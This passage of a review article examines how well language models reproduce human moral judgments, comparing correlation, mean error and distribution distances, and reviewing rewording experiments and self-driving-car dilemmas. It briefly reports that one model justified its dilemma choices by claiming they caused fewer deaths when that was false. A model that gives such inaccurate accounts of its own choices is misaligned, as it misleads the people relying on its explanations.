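# Whether language models can reproduce human opinion on moral questions, and how morality compares with science and economics

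## What it means for a language model to reproduce human opinion

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked these models the questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, and compared the answers. Some want to test a questionnaire cheaply before paying human respondents. Others want to know whose views a widely used assistant passes on. In an early result on moral questions, *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and average human ratings across 464 short scenarios, including one about yelling at a server.

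A model's moral judgments can have a 0.95 correlation with people's even if the model misjudges how wrong almost every act seems to them. The correlation also doesn't show how much people disagree with each other. Researchers have also tested models on science and economics, and one hypothesis is that morality and science items are easier to match than economics items. Testing it requires a definition of "match" that means the same thing in all three subjects, and most of the difficulty is in finding one.

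### What training does to the answers

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. For each passage in a very large collection, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually followed more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment.

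Suppose 40 percent of the writers who judge a customer for yelling at a server call it very wrong, 30 percent wrong, 20 percent slightly wrong and 10 percent not wrong at all. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match these percentages, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for any of these answers approaches zero. Training on text therefore pushes a base model to cover the whole spread of what people write. What people write is a skewed sample of what they think and do, a point *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes about internet text.

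Most users only ever use a post-trained model, which is a base model trained further to act as a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 data sets of human answers, explains how this reward can narrow the spread of a model's answers. The model earns more reward by concentrating its probability on one well-liked response, even where many people would have given a different one. The same training also makes the model better at following instructions, including an instruction to describe a population, so the net effect on any given task is hard to predict. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) discusses another explanation for the narrowing, which is that the post-trained model may be playing an assistant who plays the survey respondent, with much of the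 variety lost in between. The paper leaves open whether this or a plain loss of randomness is the better explanation.

### What to match, and how to ask

An item is one survey question or one scenario to be rated, with its answer options. For example, a survey might ask how wrong it is for a customer to yell at a server who has brought the wrong dish, with the options 1 (very wrong), 2 (wrong), 3 (slightly wrong) and 4 (not wrong at all). In a hypothetical survey, 40 percent of people choose 1, 30 percent choose 2, 20 percent choose 3 and 10 percent choose 4.

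If people rate an act from 1 ("very wrong") to 4 ("not wrong at all") and their average answer is 2.0, a model might match that average, the response distribution (the share of people who choose each option), or one person's answer, such as a retired teacher's 3. A model that matches the average may still get the distribution wrong, because the average would be 2.0 if everybody chose "wrong", but also if two thirds chose "very wrong" and one third "not wrong at all". A model could also get every share right and still attach the answers to the wrong people.

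There are also three ways of asking. The simplest is to ask for the model's own view, with no person or population to imitate. The result is called the model's "own answer", a label that describes the prompt and implies nothing about beliefs. For the server item, the model might return a 1. Asking again rarely produces the other answers that people give. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 2,939 everyday conflicts, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on all three runs in 96.1 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6 percent. Treating repeated own answers as a sample of the public would therefore make the public look nearly unanimous.

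In emulation, the model answers a question many times, each time as an individual respondent, and the researcher adds up the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base models the opening of an interview transcript and let them continue with the participant's reply, 100 times per question. A second model then sorted the free-text replies into the answer options. It agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of a sample of 200, so the sorting adds some error. Other researchers read the share of each answer directly from the probabilities that a base model gives to the option letters, but these probabilities also depend on the order of the options.

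Persona prompting is emulation in which the prompt describes the person the model should imitate, using traits such as age, sex, party or country. For the server item, one prompt would describe the retired teacher, another a student, and so on through the sample. This is the natural way to try to reproduce one person's answer, and combining the answers from all the personas also gives a response distribution.

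Estimation means asking the model directly for a population's average answer or the share of people who would choose each answer. For the server item, the prompt might be "what percentage of American adults would choose each of these four answers?", and a good reply would be 40, 30, 20 and 10. Anthis and colleagues describe emulation as using the model as a subject and estimation as using it as an expert. They expect the expert prompt to become more attractive as developers tune models more heavily to be assistants. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models were better at emulation and post-trained models were generally better at estimation.

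Studies often mix asking a model for its own answers with asking it to predict people's answers, sometimes within one paper. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 144 moral scenarios rated by Americans and 38 items on family values from a survey in 32 countries. It compared people's mean ratings of the scenarios with the model's own ratings, but for the family items it asked the model to estimate the human mean. Its "repeated sampling" likewise means 500 of the model's own answers for the scenarios and 500 emulated respondents for the family items. Both choices are reasonable, but a better score on one data set than on the other could come from the prompt as easily as from the subject matter. A close match with the model's own answers shows that its verdicts lie near the human average, while a close estimate shows that it can predict that average,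 whatever its own verdict would be.

### Correlation and mean error

Correlation across items asks whether the model puts the items in the same order, with similar relative gaps, as people do. With $h_k$ for the human average on item $k$ and $m_k$ for the model's number,

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)(h_k-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2}}.$$

Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change $r$, because the formula subtracts the mean of each set of ratings and divides by its spread.

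Suppose people rate five acts at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). A model that returns −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 is one point too high on every act, and a model that returns −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 doubles every human rating. Both models' ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human ratings.

Something close to this stretching happens in practice. Matthew Grizzard and his co-workers compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. Their scores also clustered, with one model using nine distinct scores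 for all 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 values.

Mean error can reveal differences between a model's answers and people's answers that correlation misses. The average of the signed errors shows whether the model's answers are consistently too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so this average is zero for the stretched model above. The average of the absolute errors is 1.2 points for that model. The average of the squared errors is 2.0, and it gives large errors more weight.

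Correlation and mean squared error can rank models in opposite order. In the scenario data of Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest correlation of four models, 0.97, with a mean squared error of 1.00. The much smaller Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error, 0.57. These errors correspond to a typical miss of about 1.0 points on the rating scale for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen. Which model matches people better depends on whether the order of the ratings or their level matters more.

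### Distances between response distributions

To compare whole response distributions, most researchers use one of two distances. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. With $H(i)$ for the share of people who choose option $i$ and $M(i)$ for the model's share,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i)-M(i)|.$$

It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and equals the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

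Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers must move along the scale. For options in a fixed order, one adds up the shares from the bottom to each option, takes the absolute gap between people and model at each step, and sums the gaps:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(H(j)-M(j)\big)\Big|,$$

where $K$ is the number of options. If a model moves 10 percent of the answers from "very wrong" to "wrong", both distances are 0.10. If it moves the same 10 percent to "not wrong at all", total variation distance is still 0.10, while Wasserstein distance is 0.30.

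The invented survey on the server shows how far apart the measures can be. All shares are percentages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Error of the mean | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | | | |
| Model that always answers 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Model that leans towards "very wrong" | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
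| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The model that always answers 2 has a perfect mean, but 70 percent of its answers would have to change to match the distribution of people's answers. Its Wasserstein distance is 0.8, the sum of the gaps in the running totals (0.4, 0.3 and 0.1). The model that leans towards "very wrong" misses the mean by 0.6 but is much closer to people's distribution, with a total variation distance of 0.30. The model that always answers 2 would therefore look better in a study that reports only averages, and worse in one that reports only response distributions.

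Such reversals are common enough to worry about. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, ran four small post-trained models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey and scored each set-up both by squared error of the averages and by a distance between response distributions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.83 for Mistral 7B but only 0.28 for Llama 3 8B.

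Libovický also checked how answers to different questions correlate, which item-by-item measures cannot show. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral 7B set-up with the best averages gave answers that were far more strongly correlated than those of any human population in his data.

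### The floor and the ceiling

In the last row of the table, on yelling at servers, guessing that every option is equally popular gets closer to the human shares than either model does. This guess requires no knowledge of the topic, and its error is called the uniform baseline. We need that baseline to judge whether a total variation distance of 0.30 is good or bad.

The baseline's accuracy also depends on the items, because equal shares are a good guess where people are evenly split and a very poor one where nearly everybody agrees. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the highest total variation distances on surveys with an average of 7 options and the lowest on one with an average of 3.1, which it attributes partly to the difference in options. If a model's raw distance is 0.2 on morality items and 0.3 on economics items, the gap may therefore have little to do with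 morality or economics.

Hu and colleagues build the baseline into their score,

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{uniform})}\right),$$

so that 0 is no better than equal shares and 100 is a perfect match. (In practice they divide by the average uniform error of the whole data set, since a single item with evenly split answers would otherwise blow up the score.) On the server item, the model that leans towards "very wrong" scores −50 and the model that always answers 2 scores −250. Real models do this too. The best of the 45 that Hu and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.8 in 2025, and ten scored below zero.

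The human ceiling is how well one half of a human sample predicts the other half, which is the best match a model can be expected to reach. Two random halves of a survey differ by chance. If answers are distributed as in the server item, the total variation distance between halves is about 0.09 with 100 people in each and about 0.03 with 1,000 in each. Dillion and colleagues found that two halves of their sample differed by 0.23 points per scenario on average, on a scale from −4 to +4, so a model that misses by 0.3 points is about as accurate as can be expected.

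A model's distance from human opinion can be interpreted by comparing it with the distances for an uninformed guess and for a resampled group of humans. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) computed Wasserstein distances on about 500 American opinion questions. An uninformed guess, which gives every answer an equal share, scored 0.178, and the resampled humans scored 0.031. Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 when prompted with a respondent's group in a question-and-answer format, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap between the guess and the humans. The same model scored 0.209, worse than the uninformed guess, when told to answer "as if" it belonged to the group.

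*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) shows the same sensitivity, with differences between humans as the baseline. On a scale that measures belief in a just world, two halves of the human sample differed by 0.05. Across different configurations of models and settings, the difference from the human sample averaged 0.19, with the central 95 percent between 0.04 and 0.36. A researcher's choice of configuration could therefore determine whether the model appears to reproduce human responses.

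Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable if the papers use different scales. Grief-Albert and colleagues measure Wasserstein distance in option positions, so a uniform guess scores 0.582 on their four-option items. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where a uniform guess scores about 0.2. Papers that score out of 100 also define 100 differently. Hu and colleagues define it as a perfect match, which even a fresh human sample would miss, while *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) defines it as the match between two resampled human data sets. A model that answered the server item with 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent would score 75 if 100 meant a perfect match, and 88 if it meant the match between two halves of 1,000 people.

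A person's own consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares 200 people's responses with their own responses two weeks later. They repeated their answer on 80 percent of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, but made the same choice in only 53 percent of economic games. If a model predicts individual opinions more accurately than individual choices in games, the reason may just be that people are less consistent in the games.

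### Moral, scientific and economic items

A moral item, such as the server item, is about whether an act, a person or a practice is right or wrong, or what people owe one another. A scientific item is about what is true of the natural world, such as whether human activity is the main cause of global warming. An economic item is about prices, work, income, trade or the policies that affect them, for example whether rent control reduces the supply of housing.

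Existing data sets don't follow such definitions strictly. Dillion and colleagues kept family questions about moral values and dropped descriptive ones, such as how many people live in the household, but their set still contains an item on the ideal number of children. The economic survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used contains a question about the respondent's own household finances, and the answer is more a report about one's life than an opinion. Libovický removed such questions, including ones on income and health, because models would probably have refused to answer them.

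Some items belong to two subjects. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends on what a higher wage does to employment, which is economics, and on what a full-time worker deserves, which is morality. Editing the genes of embryos raises a scientific question about safety and a moral one about what parents may choose for their children. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) classifies embryo editing as a moral dilemma, along with autonomous weapons and predictive policing, but it could equally appear in a survey on science. The best solution is to split such an item in two or, where that is impossible, to check whether the comparison between subjects still holds when the item is moved from one subject to the other.

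Questions on the same subject can be of different kinds. Hu and colleagues distinguish judgments about something external, choices among actions, descriptions of oneself and factual problems. A moral item can be a judgment (how wrong was the customer?) or a choice (would you divert the train?), and an economic item can be an opinion on taxes or a decision in a game played for money. If a study takes its morality items from rating tasks and its economics items from games, it compares two kinds of task as well as two subjects.

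Science and parts of economics also have experts, whose opinion is another possible target for a model to reproduce. The expert–public gap is the difference between the share of experts and the share of the public who accept a statement. If 90 percent of experts and 60 percent of the public accept it, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model whose own answers follow the experts will seem to reproduce public opinion poorly on statements with a large gap, even if it could easily estimate the share of the public who accept them.

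Many moral questions have no experts whose agreement would settle them. Some remain contested even among informed people because their values differ. For example, people who knew all the medical facts would still disagree about whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life.

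## How closely models match average moral judgments

*Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgments and people's on 464 scenarios, and most work on this question starts from that result. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the researchers first gave the model 16 other scenarios. This may have raised the correlation, because examples with ratings can teach a model how people use the scale. The scenarios also came from published psychology papers, so GPT-3.5's training text could have included them, perhaps with the ratings.

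### Original scenarios and new ones

Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray, who had all worked on the 2023 study, joined new co-authors in 2026 to write new versions of 72 of its scenarios. These changed the moral content as well as the wording, varying how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, and whether the agent meant it. An online sample of 727 Americans, representative in ethnicity, gender and age, rated all 144 scenarios, original and new, from −4 to +4. Four models then rated them on the same scale, with no rated examples in the prompt.

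| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, the newest of the four models (August 2025). The models' absolute error was only 0.08 points higher on a new scenario than on its original, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. A model that only recalled published ratings would have done much worse on the new scenarios, so memory probably explains little of the match. But the new scenarios closely resemble the originals, and a set written from scratch would be a harder test.

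The errors are more of a problem. All four models' ratings differed significantly from the human averages. Dillion and colleagues reply that the two halves of their human sample also differed significantly, by an average of 0.23 points. That is a fair response to the significance test, but the size of the errors still matters. If the gaps between the halves follow a bell curve, their mean square is about 0.08. Over all the scenarios, Qwen's mean squared error is about seven times that, and GPT-5's is about twelve times.

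Where do GPT-5's errors come from, if its correlation is so high? The mean squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar m-\bar h)^2 + (s_m-s_h)^2 + 2\,s_m s_h\,(1-r),$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the average ratings of the model and of people, and $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of their ratings across scenarios. The first part is a general lean towards harshness or leniency. GPT-5 had practically none on the original scenarios, and among the four models only GPT-3.5 had a detectable one, towards harsher ratings of the original scenarios. The third part is what remains when the model puts acts in a different order or at different relative distances.

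If GPT-5's ratings were exactly as spread out as people's, the third part would have to produce the whole error of 0.90. With a correlation of 0.98, that would require a standard deviation of about 4.7, but ratings between −4 and +4 cannot have a standard deviation above 4. So the spread must differ, and the most likely reason is that GPT-5's ratings are too extreme in both directions, as Grizzard and his co-workers found for two earlier OpenAI models.

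This kind of error is easy to correct. A researcher with human ratings for a few dozen scenarios can work out how much to shrink the model's ratings and apply the same correction to its ratings of the other scenarios.

However, researchers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to find its bad ratings. Dillion and colleagues had the three OpenAI models report their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5's confidence was almost uncorrelated with its absolute error (−0.02). GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate when it reported more confidence, while GPT-4o-mini was slightly less accurate.

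### Why high correlations come easily

A correlation depends on how far apart the items are, as well as on how accurate the model is. Suppose a model's rating is always the human average plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The correlation to expect is then

$$r = \frac{s_h}{\sqrt{s_h^2+0.7^2}}.$$

The same errors give an $r$ of 0.97 when the scenarios run from cruelty to kindness and the human averages have a standard deviation of 2.8, but only 0.58 when the scenarios are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.5.

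The scenarios in this line of research have moral ratings that are very far apart. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had Americans re-rate 30 scenarios from the 2023 set and published the average for each. People approved of 16 of the acts, with averages between 2.40 and 3.40, and condemned the other 14, with averages between −1.96 and −3.49, so no scenario had an average between −1.96 and 2.40.

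A rule that returns +1 for each of the 16 approved acts and −1 for each of the 14 condemned ones produces ratings that have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o-mini's correlation on the same scenarios was also 0.99. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score just by separating the approved acts from the condemned ones, and such a score is no evidence that it can do more than that.

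In the published averages, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at about 0.56 among the 14 condemned acts and about −0.1, effectively zero, among the 16 approved acts. These figures are rough because there are so few scenarios, but they are far below 0.99. For example, people rated shaking a crying baby until it suffered brain damage 1.1 points worse than closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor. GPT-4o-mini put the two acts only half a point apart, because it rated the elevator incident at −3.47 on a scale that ends at −4.

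A better test would use close cases, meaning acts on the same side of neutral that people still rank with some consistency, such as returning a borrowed car with an empty tank and returning it a day late. The score could be the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as people do, with 50 percent expected from guessing. Such a test needs more human raters than the usual one. Ratings of a single scenario in the 2026 data have a standard deviation of roughly 1.35 points, so each scenario needs about 160 raters for a difference of 0.3 points between two averages to be twice its standard error.

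Close cases matter because most researchers want a model for them. For example, a psychologist who tests whether an apology makes a theft seem less wrong compares a theft followed by an apology with one that isn't, and already knows that people disapprove of both.

### When a changed word reverses the meaning

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models match people on familiar scenarios because the text resembles the models' training data, and that they would stop matching if a small change in wording changed the meaning. They wrote a second version of each of their 30 scenarios, sometimes by changing a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 American participants to rate either the originals or the reworded versions. Four models rated both versions after seeing a few rated examples, as in the 2023 study.

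The table lists some of the pairs, with the average rating before and after the change.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | Finding it and trying to locate its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
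| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off his beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

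The averages moved by 2.20 points per pair for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They moved by 1.25 points for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The human average crossed from one side of neutral to the other in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's did so in none.

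The models' correlations with people's ratings fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 (GPT-3.5) and 0.64 (Llama) on the reworded ones. Even these figures overstate how well the OpenAI models responded to the rewording. People's ratings of the reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.53 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of those scenarios and 0.52 with its ratings of the originals, so the model would have matched people about as well without seeing the new wording. Llama's ratings of the reworded scenarios matched people's somewhat better than its ratings of the originals did (0.64 against 0.55).

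Dillion and colleagues reply that much of this failure is due to the test. If people can't make sense of a scenario, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, their average rating is a poor target for a model. Dillion and colleagues had participants rate how confusing the scenarios were. The reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for new scenarios that Dillion and colleagues wrote. People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the originals.

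The models made larger errors on scenarios that were more confusing or drew more disagreement. Across all the scenarios, each extra point of confusion was associated with 0.55 points more error, and each extra point in the standard deviation of human ratings with about one point more. Dillion and colleagues then tested whether these two factors could explain the effect of the rewording. Their own four models missed people's averages by 1.08 points more on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Controlling for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Controlling for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer significant.

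The reply answers part of the objection. Several of the scenarios are too odd to reveal much about moral judgment, and confusion seems to explain some of the gap. Schröder and colleagues had warned their participants that bizarre words were not errors. That rules out some misreadings, but it doesn't help participants judge how ethical it is to protect a tree from a kitten.

This doesn't settle the objection, though. The confidence interval around the last estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so 30 pairs of scenarios are too few to tell a gap of zero from the full original gap. Adjusting for disagreement is also questionable. People may disagree about a scenario because it is badly written or because it is morally hard, and failing on morally hard scenarios is a real failure. Dillion and colleagues make this point too. For example, the reworded prisoners scenario has the widest spread of ratings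 in the set, with a standard deviation of 2.93. Some raters may have read "rightfully" as "wrongfully", and others may think that prisons hold too many people. Either way, GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged rating of 3.81 is hard to justify, and so is its approving rating of someone who finds a briefcase and looks for the key.

The good results on the 72 new scenarios of Dillion and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Those scenarios changed the words along with the meaning, so a model had plenty of text to go on, whereas Schröder and colleagues deliberately kept the words nearly constant. Dillion and colleagues also compared the size of the errors before and after the change. This measure is indirect, because if a rewrite makes a cruel act somewhat less cruel, a model that ignores the rewrite may still give a rating close to the human average. A more direct measure would compare how far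 people's ratings moved in each pair with how far the model's moved.

The objection is best supported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which often ignored a word that changed the moral meaning of a sentence, even when the sentence made perfect sense. The broader conclusion that language models respond to the text and not to its meaning has less support. Llama and Centaur responded to the change about half as strongly as people did, and after correction for multiple tests their ratings were not significantly more alike across the two wordings than people's were. The gap of 1.08 points is an average over four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so it could hide a large improvement from the oldest to the newest.

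Some indirect evidence suggests such an improvement. Dillion and colleagues asked the OpenAI models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. The correlation with people's own ratings was 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. A model that can predict which sentences will confuse people presumably detects the odd word, but it may not change its moral rating as people do. Running newer models on the clear pairs alone would be an inexpensive way to test this.

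### Forced choices between lives

Much of moral psychology is about dilemmas, which ratings of single acts leave out. In a dilemma, the respondent has to choose between options that all have drawbacks. Dilemmas are closer to the missing test of close cases, since neither option is plainly good.

Early results were inconsistent. In 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that models, like people, tended to reject such sacrifices, but that the models' answers depended more than people's did on whether the harm was up close and personal. The models responded too much to this difference, whereas in the rewording experiment they had responded too little to a change that mattered to people.

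In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Both models chose to save the greater number in some scenarios and refused to do harm in others. This is enough to reject the common expectation that a machine will simply count lives, but 12 scenarios are too few to measure how close the models are to people.

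The largest data sets come from the Moral Machine, an experiment on public opinion about self-driving cars. The brakes of a car fail, and the respondent chooses who dies. The scenarios vary nine attributes at random, including whether the potential victims are humans or pets, young or old, and passengers or pedestrians. For each attribute, researchers calculate how much it changes the probability that a group is spared, averaged over everything else in the scenario. An effect of 0 means the attribute makes no difference, and an effect of 1 means it decides every case. Human respondents spare a group about 60 percentage points more often if it consists of humans rather than pets, which is an effect of about 0.6.

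Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put up to 50,000 such scenarios to each of four models. The choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people's. Both models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Google's PaLM 2 slightly favored smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it for reasons, it often replied that its choice would cause fewer deaths, even when that was false.

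A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), covered 52 models. It measured each model's distance from people as the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's nine effects and people's. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closest, at 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for models that anyone can download. Larger downloadable models tended to be closer to people, and those with more than 10 billion parameters had a median of 0.9.

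A model that flipped a coin in every scenario provides a baseline for these distances. It would have an effect of 0 for every attribute, and its distance from people would be at least 1.1, based on the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report. So the median downloadable model was no closer to human preferences than this baseline, and the median proprietary model was only somewhat closer. Two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were much further away than the baseline, at about 2.0.

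GPT-4's remaining distance from people comes mostly from how strong its preferences are, not from their direction. Its effects for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. It also gave more weight than people did to obeying the law, being a pedestrian and being female. These five differences alone produce a distance of about 0.7. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto treat such exaggerated preferences as a concern, and they might be one in a self-driving car. But the comparison with people is a little unfair, because the human effect of 0.6 is an average of people who always spare the humans and people who weigh up several things. One person with a firm rule would also have an effect close to 1, and a model that gives its own answer is more like that person than like the whole group.

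Newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer to people's judgments. The distance for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models, at 0.9 to 1.0, were further from people than GPT-4. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of −0.7, while a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly, with an effect of +0.7. Google is unlikely to have reversed the model's ethics between two updates, and there is a more ordinary explanation.

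Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated Takemoto's experiment on Llama 2 7B and got virtually the same results. They then changed only the labels of the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly all the model's preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, regardless of who would die.

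Oh and Demberg found that a model that always picks the same label can seem to have moral preferences because Takemoto's program did not balance the two options when it generated the scenarios. In the scenarios about pets and humans, for instance, the first option favored the pets about three times as often as it favored the humans. In those about passengers and pedestrians, each group was always on the same side. Any habit of choosing the first or the second option therefore appeared in the results as a preference for one group over another. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios by the earlier method, so the same flaw probably affects their distances, most of all for small models. A change in which option a model habitually chooses could also produce a reversal like that of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

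Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested seven more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" at least 95 percent of the time, and many attributes had effects near zero on their choices. The larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, were influenced much less by the labels and had clearer preferences, though these often differed from those in Takemoto's study.

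They also tested four of the downloadable models with 16 versions of the prompt that all meant the same thing. Some versions swapped the order of the options, and others changed the punctuation or turned the instruction into a question.

| Model | Answers that changed with "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | Answers that changed when the options swapped places | Scenarios with the same answer in all 16 versions |
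|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. This is hard to dispute for the three small models, but the evidence on Llama 3.1 70B is more mixed and varies by attribute. Oh and Demberg used about 1,000 scenarios per attribute, in which the two groups differed only in that attribute, and counted how often the model's answers to three versions of the prompt were not all the same. With random answers, this would happen 75 percent of the time. The figure was 70 percent for men against women, so the model had hardly any stable preference there. It was 16 percent for humans against pets and 22 percent for larger against smaller groups. The model was therefore most consistent on the two attributes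 where people's own preferences are strongest, while people's preferences on gender are very weak.

As a control, Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemma with a choice between killing a group of people and sparing them. They report high accuracy across prompts, which means the models understood the task and failed only when both options involved harm. The rating studies show the same pattern: models are near-perfect at telling kind acts from cruel ones but much weaker at ranking acts within either group. The prompt tests covered only downloadable models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how often changing a label would still alter the answers of GPT-5 or newer models.

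## Whether models capture moral disagreement

In Dillion and colleagues' 2026 scenario data, people's ratings of a single scenario have a standard deviation of about 1.35 points on a scale from −4 to +4. If an act averages −2, a fair number of people therefore rate it −4, and about as many rate it neutral or above. A model that answers −2 gives the correct average but doesn't show how much people disagree. Researchers commonly try to recover the disagreement by asking the model the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as a sample of people, but this works badly.

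### Why 500 answers are not 500 people

Dillion and colleagues had four post-trained models rate each of their 144 scenarios 500 times. The answers can differ from run to run only because the program picks each fragment of text at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the picks are. If $z_i$ is the model's score for fragment $i$, the program picks that fragment with probability

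$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

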